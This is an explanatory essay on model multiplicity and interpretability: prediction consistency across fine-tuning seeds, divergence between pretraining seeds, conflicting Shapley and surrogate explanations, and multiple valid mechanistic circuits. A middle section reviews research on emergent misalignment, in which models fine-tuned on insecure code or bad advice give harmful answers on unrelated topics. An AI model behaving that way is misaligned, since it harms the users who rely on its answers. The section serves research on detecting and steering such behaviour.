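Retraining a model dozens of times to find out which answers change takes a lot of computation. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) tried to use a single fine-tuned model to predict which answers would change. They turned each row of a table, such as a loan applicant's record, into sentences that state the value in each column, then fine-tuned language models on 64, 128 or 512 rows.

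To measure the real disagreement, they trained 40 models from different seeds and set a tolerance of two percentage points in accuracy. They measured discrepancy and arbitrariness. Arbitrariness is like ambiguity, but it counts a case whenever any two models conflict, without a fixed reference model. They also measured how often pairs of models disagreed and how much the predicted probabilities varied.

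On the German Credit data set, with 512 training rows, the models had an average accuracy of 72%. On average, two models disagreed on 7% of cases, but at least two of the models disagreed on 23% of cases. More training data did not always reduce arbitrariness. Going from 64 to 512 rows lowered it from 19% to 8% on a data set about cars, but raised it from 6% to 18% on one about heart disease.

The stability score of a prediction depends on what the model does with slightly altered inputs. A language model first converts its input into lists of numbers, called an embedding. Hamman and colleagues sample k points near the embedding x of a case and compute

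S(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σᵢ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

where f is the model's probability for the class it predicts at x. The first term is the average confidence nearby, and the second subtracts the average change in confidence. Suppose the model gives a loan approval a probability of 0.9, and four nearby points get 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.7 and the average change is 0.2, so the score is 0.5. If all four had received 0.88, the score would be 0.86. A neighbour with higher confidence than x adds as much to the first term as to the second, so only drops in confidence lower the score, and the score can never exceed f(x).

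The paper also proves a probabilistic guarantee. It treats the fine-tuned model as a random draw from the models that the training process could have produced, and writes f̄(x) for their average prediction. Then, for a large enough margin ε,

P( f̄(x) ≥ S(x) − ε ) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/32)

A high score therefore makes a low average prediction unlikely. But with the 30 samples used in the experiments and a margin of 0.3, the bound guarantees a probability of only about 8%. Reaching 95% would take about 1,065 samples. The margin must also exceed a quantity that depends on how much the fine-tuned models differ near x, which is normally unknown.

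The guarantee also applies to the average model, and the next retrained model may differ from that average. If four fifths of the possible models gave the applicant 0.85 and the rest gave 0.1, the average would be 0.7, but one retrained model in five would still reject the applicant.

The experiments support using the score more strongly than the theorem does. With 128 training rows, cases with higher stability scores tended to have less disagreement among the 40 models on five of six data sets, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.96 in absolute value. The range for the model's confidence alone was 0.26 to 0.93 on the same five. On German Credit, the correlation was 0.54 for the score and 0.57 for confidence. In a larger test with 100 models, retraining and evaluating them all took about 550 minutes, while training one model and computing the scores took 24.

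An auditor could use the score to mark decisions that are likely to change if the developer runs the same training again. Hamman and colleagues did not design it for big changes to the data or training settings, and they warn that it may work poorly after them.

### Different seeds in pretraining

A developer may also replace the base model. To see how far the seed alone can change a base model, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared whole distributions over the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

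KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s after the same text. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If one model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23 with natural logarithms. Both models would answer "yes", so a benchmark that records only the top answer would miss the difference.

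The researchers averaged this divergence over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in a sample of text, for Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found four phases:

- Until about step 16 of training, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token, so the seeds were similar.
- Between steps 16 and 256, the seeds became much more alike as they learned how common each token is.
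- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use the preceding text.
- After that, they slowly became more alike again.

The models' loss fell throughout, including in the third phase. Two models can both get closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from each other, because there are many ways to approximate it.

Larger models became similar again faster in the last phase, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Convergence was weakest on rare tokens, where the seeds finished further apart than they began even though their predictions had improved. Nouns, verbs and adjectives also varied more between seeds than words such as "the" or "of". Large differences on rare tokens barely affect the average score, as with the vehicle's behaviour in fog. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards. The trend with size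 suggests that larger models may agree more, but the study does not show whether this extends to rare tokens.

Differences between base models can remain hidden until fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the seed. The models' final losses were within 5% of each other. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

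On new examples of the same kind, the median model reached 89% accuracy. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Models that failed on the mixed examples did as well as the others on the familiar kind. For most of the base models that the researchers fine-tuned repeatedly, the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed.

Yang and Park next tried to transfer the ability of one of the best models to two poor ones before fine-tuning. Training a poor model to copy the good model's outputs raised their agreement on the most likely next token from 81% to about 83–84%, but accuracy on mixed examples after fine-tuning stayed at 7%. Closer agreement in outputs therefore did not make the poor models respond to fine-tuning as the good one did. Training them to copy the good model's internal activations instead, both before and during fine-tuning,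 raised accuracy to 27% or 28%. Copying activations also helped in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, but only when the activations came from deeper layers.

The base model also mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in a study of larger models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested OLMo-7B and T5-11B for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. The biases varied a little across three fine-tuning seeds, slightly more than factual knowledge did. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data.

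### Narrow and general solutions

Fine-tuning data can fit both a narrow and a general rule. If every training example is reckless financial advice, a model could learn to give harmful advice about money or about anything. Both rules produce the same answers on the training data, so training loss cannot distinguish them, just as the reward in CoinRun could not distinguish going to the coin from going to the right-hand end of the level.

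Models often learn something close to the general rule, an outcome called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after it was fine-tuned on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect.

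Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for fine-tuned models that had learned the training data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using various learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on other topics. With 24 test questions, the largest difference in alignment score within such a pair was about 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and about 4 points. Lower training loss generally went with worse behaviour on other topics.

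In this setting, near-equal loss went with near-equal behaviour on average. This does not rule out the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues that found both kinds of solution and showed that the general one is easier to reach. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule but not the seed, so their results do not show how much misalignment would differ between seeds at the same loss.

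The general rule also does not apply equally to all questions and tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the base model's activations. Closer questions got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated the topic of a request from the kind of task. A model trained on harmful tutoring in one subject tended to be harmful when tutoring in others, but less so when asked for a critique.

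A single misalignment rate therefore also leaves out much about how a model behaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) replaces it with separate measurements of eight behaviours, and notes that the rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Details of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples seemed to remove a model's misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the harmful ones.

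### Using an old explanation for a retrained model

Suppose an analyst explains one checkpoint (a saved set of weights), and the developer later deploys a retrained successor. If only the fine-tuning seed has changed, the studies above suggest that most answers will stay the same, though on harder tasks a fifth or more may change. The analyst may then have explained why the old model rejected an applicant whom the new model does not reject. Even if both models reject the applicant, the taxi policies give reason to doubt that the same inputs affect both decisions equally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set.

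An explanation of one fine-tuned model can mislead engineers who apply it to a model fine-tuned on new data. Li and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. They identified a "misalignment direction", the average difference between its activations during misaligned and aligned answers, and removed that direction from its activations. The rate fell to 1.30%. When they instead removed the direction found in a model fine-tuned from the same base on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%, more than three times the original rate.

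An explanation of one model sometimes carries over to another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one base model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, in each resulting model. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Swapping these heads' outputs between models preserved much of their effect on which answers a model preferred. The test used only nine prompts.

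The results may differ because of how similar the training data sets were. All three of Haseeb and Tahir's data sets consist of advice. Li and colleagues also found that the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but the average for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

A successor with a new base model needs the most caution, since Yang and Park's models looked alike until fine-tuning exposed them to unfamiliar examples. The analyst can repeat the original test on any successor's weights, for example by removing the direction again and measuring the misalignment rate. The developer should keep the old weights, because retraining with the same seed may not reproduce them.

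## What an explanation can be about: one model, the set of good models, or the task

Retraining undermines some old explanations more than others, depending on what the analyst was trying to explain. Suppose the delivery company's analyst reports that fuel level is the most important input. The analyst may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that the deployed controller's actions depend mostly on fuel, that its network computes those actions from an internal fuel signal, that every good controller for the job depends on fuel, or that fuel is what limits deliveries in the real world.

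### Four objects of explanation

| Object of the explanation | What makes the explanation true | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| What this model outputs | The model's outputs change with its inputs as described | Contesting a decision, finding faulty behaviour |
| How this model computes | Changing the named components changes the outputs as predicted | Debugging and repair |
| What all good models share | The statement holds for every model in a stated Rashomon set | Deciding which inputs to collect, planning for a replacement model |
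| How the task or data are structured | The statement holds for the process that produced the data | Science, choosing an intervention |

A customer who wants to contest a loan refusal needs a true account of what the bank's model did with the application. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists helping people contest decisions among the reasons advocates give for explaining automated decisions. If the model counted a debt the customer had already repaid, they can challenge the refusal, whatever other models would have decided. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know how it computes its outputs, although there may be more than one good account of that computation.

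Scientists usually want to explain the process that produced the data. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx et al. (2022) define the "true explanation" as the explanation of the unknown model that generated the data, and construct a set of explanations that contains it with high probability. They note that researchers in genomics, materials discovery and economics already use explanations of fitted models for scientific inquiry.

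Certification can involve any of the four objects, depending on what the institution wants to claim. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of a hiring model that accurately predicts how long employees stay. An employer might read a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence. A correct explanation of the model's outputs would not support that reading, because people also leave jobs over working conditions or better offers. The paper proposes that institutions prepare a "validity case" that states the exact claim, the evidence for it, the limits of its use and what happens if the justification fails.

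Authors often call an explanation "faithful" without saying what it is faithful to. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls an attribution faithful if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions that training prepared the model for. Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the true relationships between features and outcomes in the data. An accurate explanation of a mistaken model is therefore faithful in the first paper's sense but not in Li's. Other terms are used inconsistently too. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that what one work calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity.

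### The argument from many good models

The existence of near-equal models threatens explanations of the task more than explanations of a particular model. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many models perform almost equally well on the task.
2. Explanations of these models conflict.
3. Performance does not show which of the models is right about the task.
4. An explanation of one good model is therefore not, by itself, an explanation of the task.

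The argument needs only two good models whose explanations conflict, but its force depends on how serious the conflicts are.

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured such conflicts on three data sets about credit and car insurance. They call two explanations contradictory if a feature raises a person's predicted risk in one model and lowers it in the other. For each data set they built two pools of models. The mixed pool contained the best 36 of 1,224 models, which could differ in type and training settings. The seed-only pool contained 100 models with the same type and settings but different random seeds. They then used Shapley values to explain the predictions for 1,000 people and compared every pair of models within each pool.

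The table shows how often two models differed in their three most important features. A different list means that at least one feature, or the direction of its effect, did not match. A contradiction means that a feature in the top three for at least one model had opposite effects in the two models.

| | Credit card payments | Serious loan delinquency | Car insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different list, mixed pool | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
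| Different list, seed-only pool | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Contradiction, mixed pool | 36.5% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Contradiction, seed-only pool | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Changing only the seed often changed the list but seldom produced a contradiction. A list can change because two similarly important features swap third and fourth place, which would matter little to most readers. Contradictions were much more common when the models also differed in type or settings. A bank that switches to a different type of model with equal accuracy therefore has more reason to expect its explanations to reverse than a bank that retrains with a new seed.

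Agreement about a prediction did not reliably indicate agreement about its explanation. On the credit card and insurance data, the spread of the models' predictions for a person was almost unrelated to how well the models' explanations agreed, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. On the delinquency data, the relationship was weak to moderate, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.58.

### Conflicts that come from the attribution method

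Some disagreement between explanations may come from the method that produces them. Brunet and colleagues ruled out one such cause by using the same random samples for every model, so two models with equal outputs everywhere would have received the same explanation. But Shapley values also depend on the reference each person is compared with. When the researchers used the average applicant as the reference instead of a sample of applicants, the seed-only contradiction rate on the credit card data rose from 2.3% to 7.9%.

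Shapley values also depend on what a model does with artificial inputs. To measure the effect of income, the method may combine one applicant's income with another person's age and debts, producing an applicant who could not exist. Test scores do not measure a model's behaviour on such inputs, so two models can agree on every realistic applicant and still have different Shapley values, much as the taxi policies might differ only in states that the taxi never reached.

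Later evidence shows that conflicts can also be small. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores with a known linear formula and trained several accurate models on them. The table shows the average size of each feature's Shapley value.

| | Credit inquiries | Length of history | Credit utilisation | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
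| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

Li takes these differences as a sign that no single explanation can be trusted, and argues that they can only grow in more complex problems. But all five models rank inquiries first and history second, as the true formula does, and disagree only about the order of two features whose true importances are almost equal. Explaining any one of them would have taught an analyst most of what there was to learn about this task. The features in the simulation were independent, though, and models can differ much more when features are correlated.

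### What further evidence can settle

More data of the same kind may never show which model is right about the task, as with the delivery records that contain no fog. Mukundan and colleagues express this with a short formula. Let o stand for everything observed and z for the hidden quantity that an explanation refers to. Any account of the two together has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

where p(o) is the distribution of the observations and q(z | o) is the account's claim about what lies behind them. Two accounts can share p(o) exactly and differ in q, so even perfect prediction of the observations would not decide between them.

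Their example is a count of disease cases, which depends on both the number of infections and the share that doctors detect. If a city records 1,000 cases, there may have been 10,000 infections with 10% detected, or 2,000 with 50% detected. Recording cases for another year would not show which is correct, but testing a random sample of residents would.

The third premise is therefore true of performance on the data in hand, but new measurements or experiments can still rule out rival models. A preference for simple models, by contrast, selects one model without showing that the others are false. Mukundan and colleagues add that an institution can act without knowing which account is true if every remaining account justifies the planned action.

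Performance can also depend on assumptions built into the labels. Courts making bail decisions want to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear, but the records do not show whether detained defendants would have appeared if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares several ways of handling these cases. The choice affected the models at least as much as the choice of model type did, and explanation methods showed that it also changed how the models reached their decisions. Each approach relies on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, so a model can score well on the completed labels and still be wrong about defendants.

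### What the argument leaves standing

An explanation of the deployed model can still be true. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) explains that choosing a particular model fixes each individual's score. The reasons for that score are facts about the chosen model, and rival models that the bank never used do not change them. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may conflict simply because each one follows its own model closely.

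They still see a problem for people who act on an explanation. An applicant might spend a year closing credit accounts because an explanation gave them as the reason for a refusal. If the bank has switched to a near-equal model by then, keeping the accounts open might have helped the applicant. The original explanation was true, but it described a model the bank no longer uses. A bank could reduce this risk by stating which version an explanation describes and how long it will use that version.

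*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) argues that robust explanations are desirable to the extent that we want to find real patterns in the world. On this view, a scientist should worry when retraining changes an explanation, but an auditor asking why one version of a model refused an applicant has less reason to. The existence of many good models is a sound objection to treating one model's explanation as a discovery about the task, provided that the models' explanations conflict on the point in question and no other evidence settles it.

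### "Faithful to What?"

A surrogate can be scored against both the model it imitates and the task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, did this for small neural networks that predict a number. For each data set, Eshbaugh trained a network, fitted a linear model directly to the data as a baseline, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. If f is the network and g is the surrogate, the surrogate's fidelity is

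λ = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

This is the usual R², with the network's output in place of the true outcome. A score of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

| Data | Surrogate's fit to the network | Surrogate's R² on the task | Linear baseline's R² | Network's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated curve, x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
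| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The simulated curve was a check that the score works, since no straight line can fit it. On the insurance data, the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs less accurately than the plain linear model. An analyst who used the surrogate's coefficients to describe medical costs would have done better to fit a linear model directly to the data.

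Eshbaugh's explanation is that the surrogate leaves out the parts that make the network more accurate. The network explains 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than the baseline does. The surrogate misses 8% of the variation in the network's output, which could include most of that advantage.

Losing that advantage would bring the surrogate down to the baseline's level, but it does not explain why the surrogate fell below it. If all the models were fitted and scored on the same large population, the baseline would be the best linear approximation to the true costs and the surrogate the best linear approximation to the network. They would differ only by the linear part of the network's error, which gives

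surrogate's error = baseline's error + linear part of the network's error

As shares of the variation in costs, this is 0.33 = 0.22 + 0.11. The network's total error is 0.13, so about 85% of it would have to be linear. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems too high for medical costs. Part of the surrogate's shortfall probably comes from sampling error or the fitting procedure, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.78 may not be typical.

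For a third data set, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income distribution and also tested them on the lowest and highest tenths. The errors below are root-mean-square errors.

| Income group | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error | Surrogate minus network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 | +0.128 |
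| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 | −0.086 |

Both models were less accurate at the top than in the middle, but the network's accuracy fell more, so the surrogate went from being less accurate than the network to being more accurate. Fidelity was nearly the same in both places, so an evaluator who looked only at fidelity would have missed this. The surrogate's better predictions at the top would even be a drawback for someone debugging the network, because a good account of the network should reproduce its mistakes.

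In the lowest tenth, fidelity fell by more than half, yet the surrogate's predictions were slightly more accurate than in the middle group. Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity to the network behaving highly nonlinearly. It could also come from the fidelity formula, which divides by the variance of the network's output within the group. If the network gave similar prices to most of these homes, an ordinary gap between network and surrogate would produce a low score.

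These experiments used only linear surrogates, networks with one or two hidden layers, and small data sets. A decision tree might have kept more of the networks' advantage. A fidelity of 0.65 is moderate and leaves about a third of the variation in the network's output unexplained. The distinction between matching a model and matching the data applies to any surrogate, but the size of the gap will vary with the surrogate, the network and the task.

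### The range across all good models

An analyst who cannot tell which good model is right about the task can still look for what the good models share. Fisher and colleagues do this with the loss ratio they use to score a feature's importance, which they call model reliance, or MR. They define model class reliance as its range over the Rashomon set:

[ min MR(f), max MR(f) ] over all f in R(ε)

If the top of the range of dependence on a feature is low, no good model depends much on the feature, and a developer can drop it with little loss in performance. If the bottom is high, every good model needs it.

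Two correlated features show how wide the range can be. Suppose a delivery's duration, Y, depends on its distance, X₁, and the number of junctions on the route, X₂, so that Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise. We measure both features from their averages and scale them so that each has variance 1, as does the noise. Longer routes have more junctions, and the correlation between the features is 0.9. For a linear model b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ with squared-error loss L, the formula for reliance on distance becomes

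MR = 1 + 2b₁(1.9 − 0.9b₂) / L

The best model has a loss of 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, all three models in the table belong to the Rashomon set.

| Model | Loss | Reliance on distance | Reliance on junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2X₁ | 1.2 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| 2X₂ | 1.2 | 1.0 | 7.3 |

Model class reliance on distance runs from about 1 to 7.3, so some good models ignore distance, while for others scrambling distance multiplies the loss by about seven. If the features were uncorrelated, the same tolerance would give a range of about 1.9 to 3.4, and every good model would rely on distance. Brunet and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a stronger positive correlation between two features widens the range that a coefficient can take and makes contradictory explanations more likely.

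The wide range shows that junctions can largely replace distance as a predictor, but not that distance has little effect on duration, since the equation that generated the data gives the two features equal weight. A company that shortened its routes without removing any junctions would need to know that equation, which the set of good predictors does not reveal.

Fisher and colleagues also offer a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among cases that match on the other features. It measures how much a model depends on information that the other features don't supply. In the example, reliance on distance becomes 1.4 for the first model, 1.6 for the second and 1 for the third. This version also avoids impossible combinations, such as a very short route with hundreds of junctions. But closely matching cases may be rare in real data.

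The range can help explain a model that nobody outside its company can inspect. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. They studied a large class of flexible models that predicted COMPAS's scores well, in effect near-equal surrogates for it, and concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. The conclusion depends on at least one surrogate relying on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders cannot check. The range is also harder to calculate for complex models, and Fisher and colleagues left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

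### Agreed rankings and averaged explanations

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) keep only the statements about feature importance on which all good models agree. If every model ranks income above age, the explanation includes that ranking. If the models disagree, it leaves the two features unranked. The explanation is therefore a partial order of the features.

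They illustrate this with five neural networks trained on simulated data. Features x₁ and x₂ had symmetrical roles in the true formula, x₃ mattered less and x₄ had no effect. For one input at which all four features had the same value, four networks ranked x₂ above x₁. The fifth ranked x₁ above x₂ and had the second-lowest test error. Averaging the networks gave x₂ an attribution of 4.65 and x₁ 3.90, which suggests a difference that does not exist in the formula. The partial order puts both above x₃, does not rank them against each other, and omits x₄ because the direction of its effect differed between networks.

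A strict consensus may leave out a lot. Laberge and colleagues also explained house prices, using all additive models whose error was at most $200 above the minimum. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage clearly lowered the best-fitting model's prediction. The consensus omitted this effect because some good models gave it the opposite direction. A larger tolerance admits more models, so fewer statements hold for all of them. Laberge and colleagues plot this decline and choose a tolerance that could be raised slightly without removing many more statements.

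Good models can also agree and be wrong. One house in the data sold for $466,000, but predictions across the whole set of good models ranged only from $350,000 to $415,000. If the models agreed on why the house was worth so much, that explanation would be of predictions that were all too low.

An explanation averaged over several models can be false of all of them. Averaging the delivery models 2X₁ and 2X₂ gives X₁ + X₂, which relies equally on distance and junctions, although each original model ignores one of them. A majority explanation can also be false of the model in use. If a company deployed the dissenting network from the simulation, "x₂ matters more than x₁" would be true of the other four networks but false of the deployed one.

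A statement that holds for every model in a Rashomon set is also true of the deployed model if that model is in the set. But analysts often examine only a sample of the set, and the deployed model may be an exception that the sample missed. The deployed model may also be outside the set because it belongs to a different model class or performs too poorly. Even a statement that is true of every model can omit the feature that decided a particular case, such as the missing garage. Someone contesting a decision therefore needs an explanation of the deployed model, even if an explanation of the set would be more stable.

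A company can avoid part of this problem by deploying the average itself as an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. An explanation of the ensemble then explains the system in use. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks with different seeds on each of five financial data sets. Explanations agreed more between two ensembles than between two single networks, with no loss of test accuracy.

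Simple ensembles needed many networks to achieve this. Ley and colleagues got more agreement from the same number of trained networks by adding small random changes to their weights, or by using further networks along paths of nearly constant loss between two trained ones. Combining the two techniques improved agreement up to five times as much as simply averaging the same number of trained networks. But all their networks shared one architecture and one training set, and averaging over seeds cannot correct an error that occurs with every seed. Greater agreement is therefore not evidence that the explanation is right about the task.

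### Training that fixes the form of the explanation

Developers can also restrict what training produces, so that every resulting model offers the same kind of explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Its developers compiled a library of over 33,000 concepts, such as topics and styles of writing, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. They then placed a layer of these concepts between the main network and the output, so that the score of each possible next token is a sum:

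score = contributions of the concepts + unexplained remainder

Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 5, of which 3 comes from a football concept, 1.5 from a concept for match reports and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing the football contribution lowers the score to 2, exactly as the explanation predicts. An explanation fitted after training is not guaranteed to predict such changes correctly, because the model may not compute with the quantities in the explanation.

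The developers also trained the model on text with hidden tokens, so an analyst can hide a word to measure its effect without giving the model a kind of input it has never seen. This addresses the problem that Shapley values have with artificial inputs, at least for interventions like those in training.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. Across a range of amounts of training compute, the performance lost by adding the concept layer did not grow with scale, and interpretability improved on measures the developers chose. The models tested were much smaller than the leading ones.

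Every training run uses the same concept library and additive form, so an analyst can compare two runs concept by concept. The contributions can still differ, because each run ends with different parameters. One model might predict "goal" mainly because of the football concept and another mainly because of the match reports concept, and each explanation would be correct for its own model. Fixing the concepts and the form makes explanations of individual models easier to verify, but it does not show which model describes language correctly.

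A concept's label may also be incomplete. The developers' example is a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The additive explanation would still predict exactly the effect of removing the variable, but a reader would misunderstand why it occurs. The developers claim a guarantee only for specified questions about the model's output, and do not claim that people can understand every part of the network.

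## Several mechanistic explanations of one model

Explanations can conflict even when an analyst chooses one model from a near-equal set and fixes its weights, because several accounts of that model's internal workings may pass the same tests.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares the workings of different language models. It scores pairs of models from 0 to 1 on how far they share a procedure for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the correct completion is "Mary". The average score was at least 0.73 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families but 0.13 between them. An explanation of a GPT-2 model may therefore not fit a Pythia model that completes the same sentences. The studies below address a separate problem, whether one GPT-2 model has a single correct explanation.

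### How researchers test a mechanistic explanation

Researchers treat a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and whose edges carry one node's output to another. A circuit is a set of these edges. To test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers keep its edges and ablate the others, which means replacing what those others carry with zeros, an average, or values recorded on a different prompt. To test whether it is necessary, they ablate the circuit and keep the other edges. A circuit for the sentence about John and Mary passes both tests if the model still prefers "Mary" with only the circuit's edges and loses that preference without them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and typically account for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

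A circuit shows where a computation happens. A full explanation also gives the algorithm that the circuit carries out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies for finding the circuit and its algorithm. An analyst can look for a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then interpret its units, or start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for neurons that behave like its variables. Analysts usually check such a match with an interchange intervention. They copy the neurons' activity from a run on one input into a run on another and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

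### A worked example: XOR

The XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a network adds its inputs to get s, calculates two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, 2s − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 3 − 2s), and outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is below 2.5.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

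An analyst who counts a unit as "on" above 0.5 will conclude that h₁ means "at least one input is 1", that h₂ means "not both inputs are 1", and that the network outputs 1 when both units are on. With a threshold of 2, the analyst will instead conclude that h₁ means "both inputs are 1", that h₂ means "neither input is 1", and that the network outputs 1 when both units are off. Both accounts use the same units and are correct for all four input pairs.

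An interchange intervention distinguishes the two accounts. If we copy h₁ = 3 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0), both units equal 3, their sum is 6, and the network outputs 0. Both units are on under either threshold, so the low-threshold account wrongly predicts 1 and the high-threshold account correctly predicts 0. The high-threshold account also correctly predicts the result of every other single-unit swap.

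### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux and colleagues found many more competing explanations in the networks they trained. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, and it was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from only two candidate algorithms. They found 159 ways to map these onto the network that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

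As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm.

These counts overstate how much the explanations conflict. Two circuits are counted as different if they differ by a single edge, and two explanations are counted as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But two different algorithms also passed every interchange intervention in one network, which is harder to dismiss. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

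Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. A language model performs many tasks with the same components, which might similarly limit the alternative explanations for each task. But size alone did not eliminate the alternatives. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

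### Alternative circuits and neuron groups in language models

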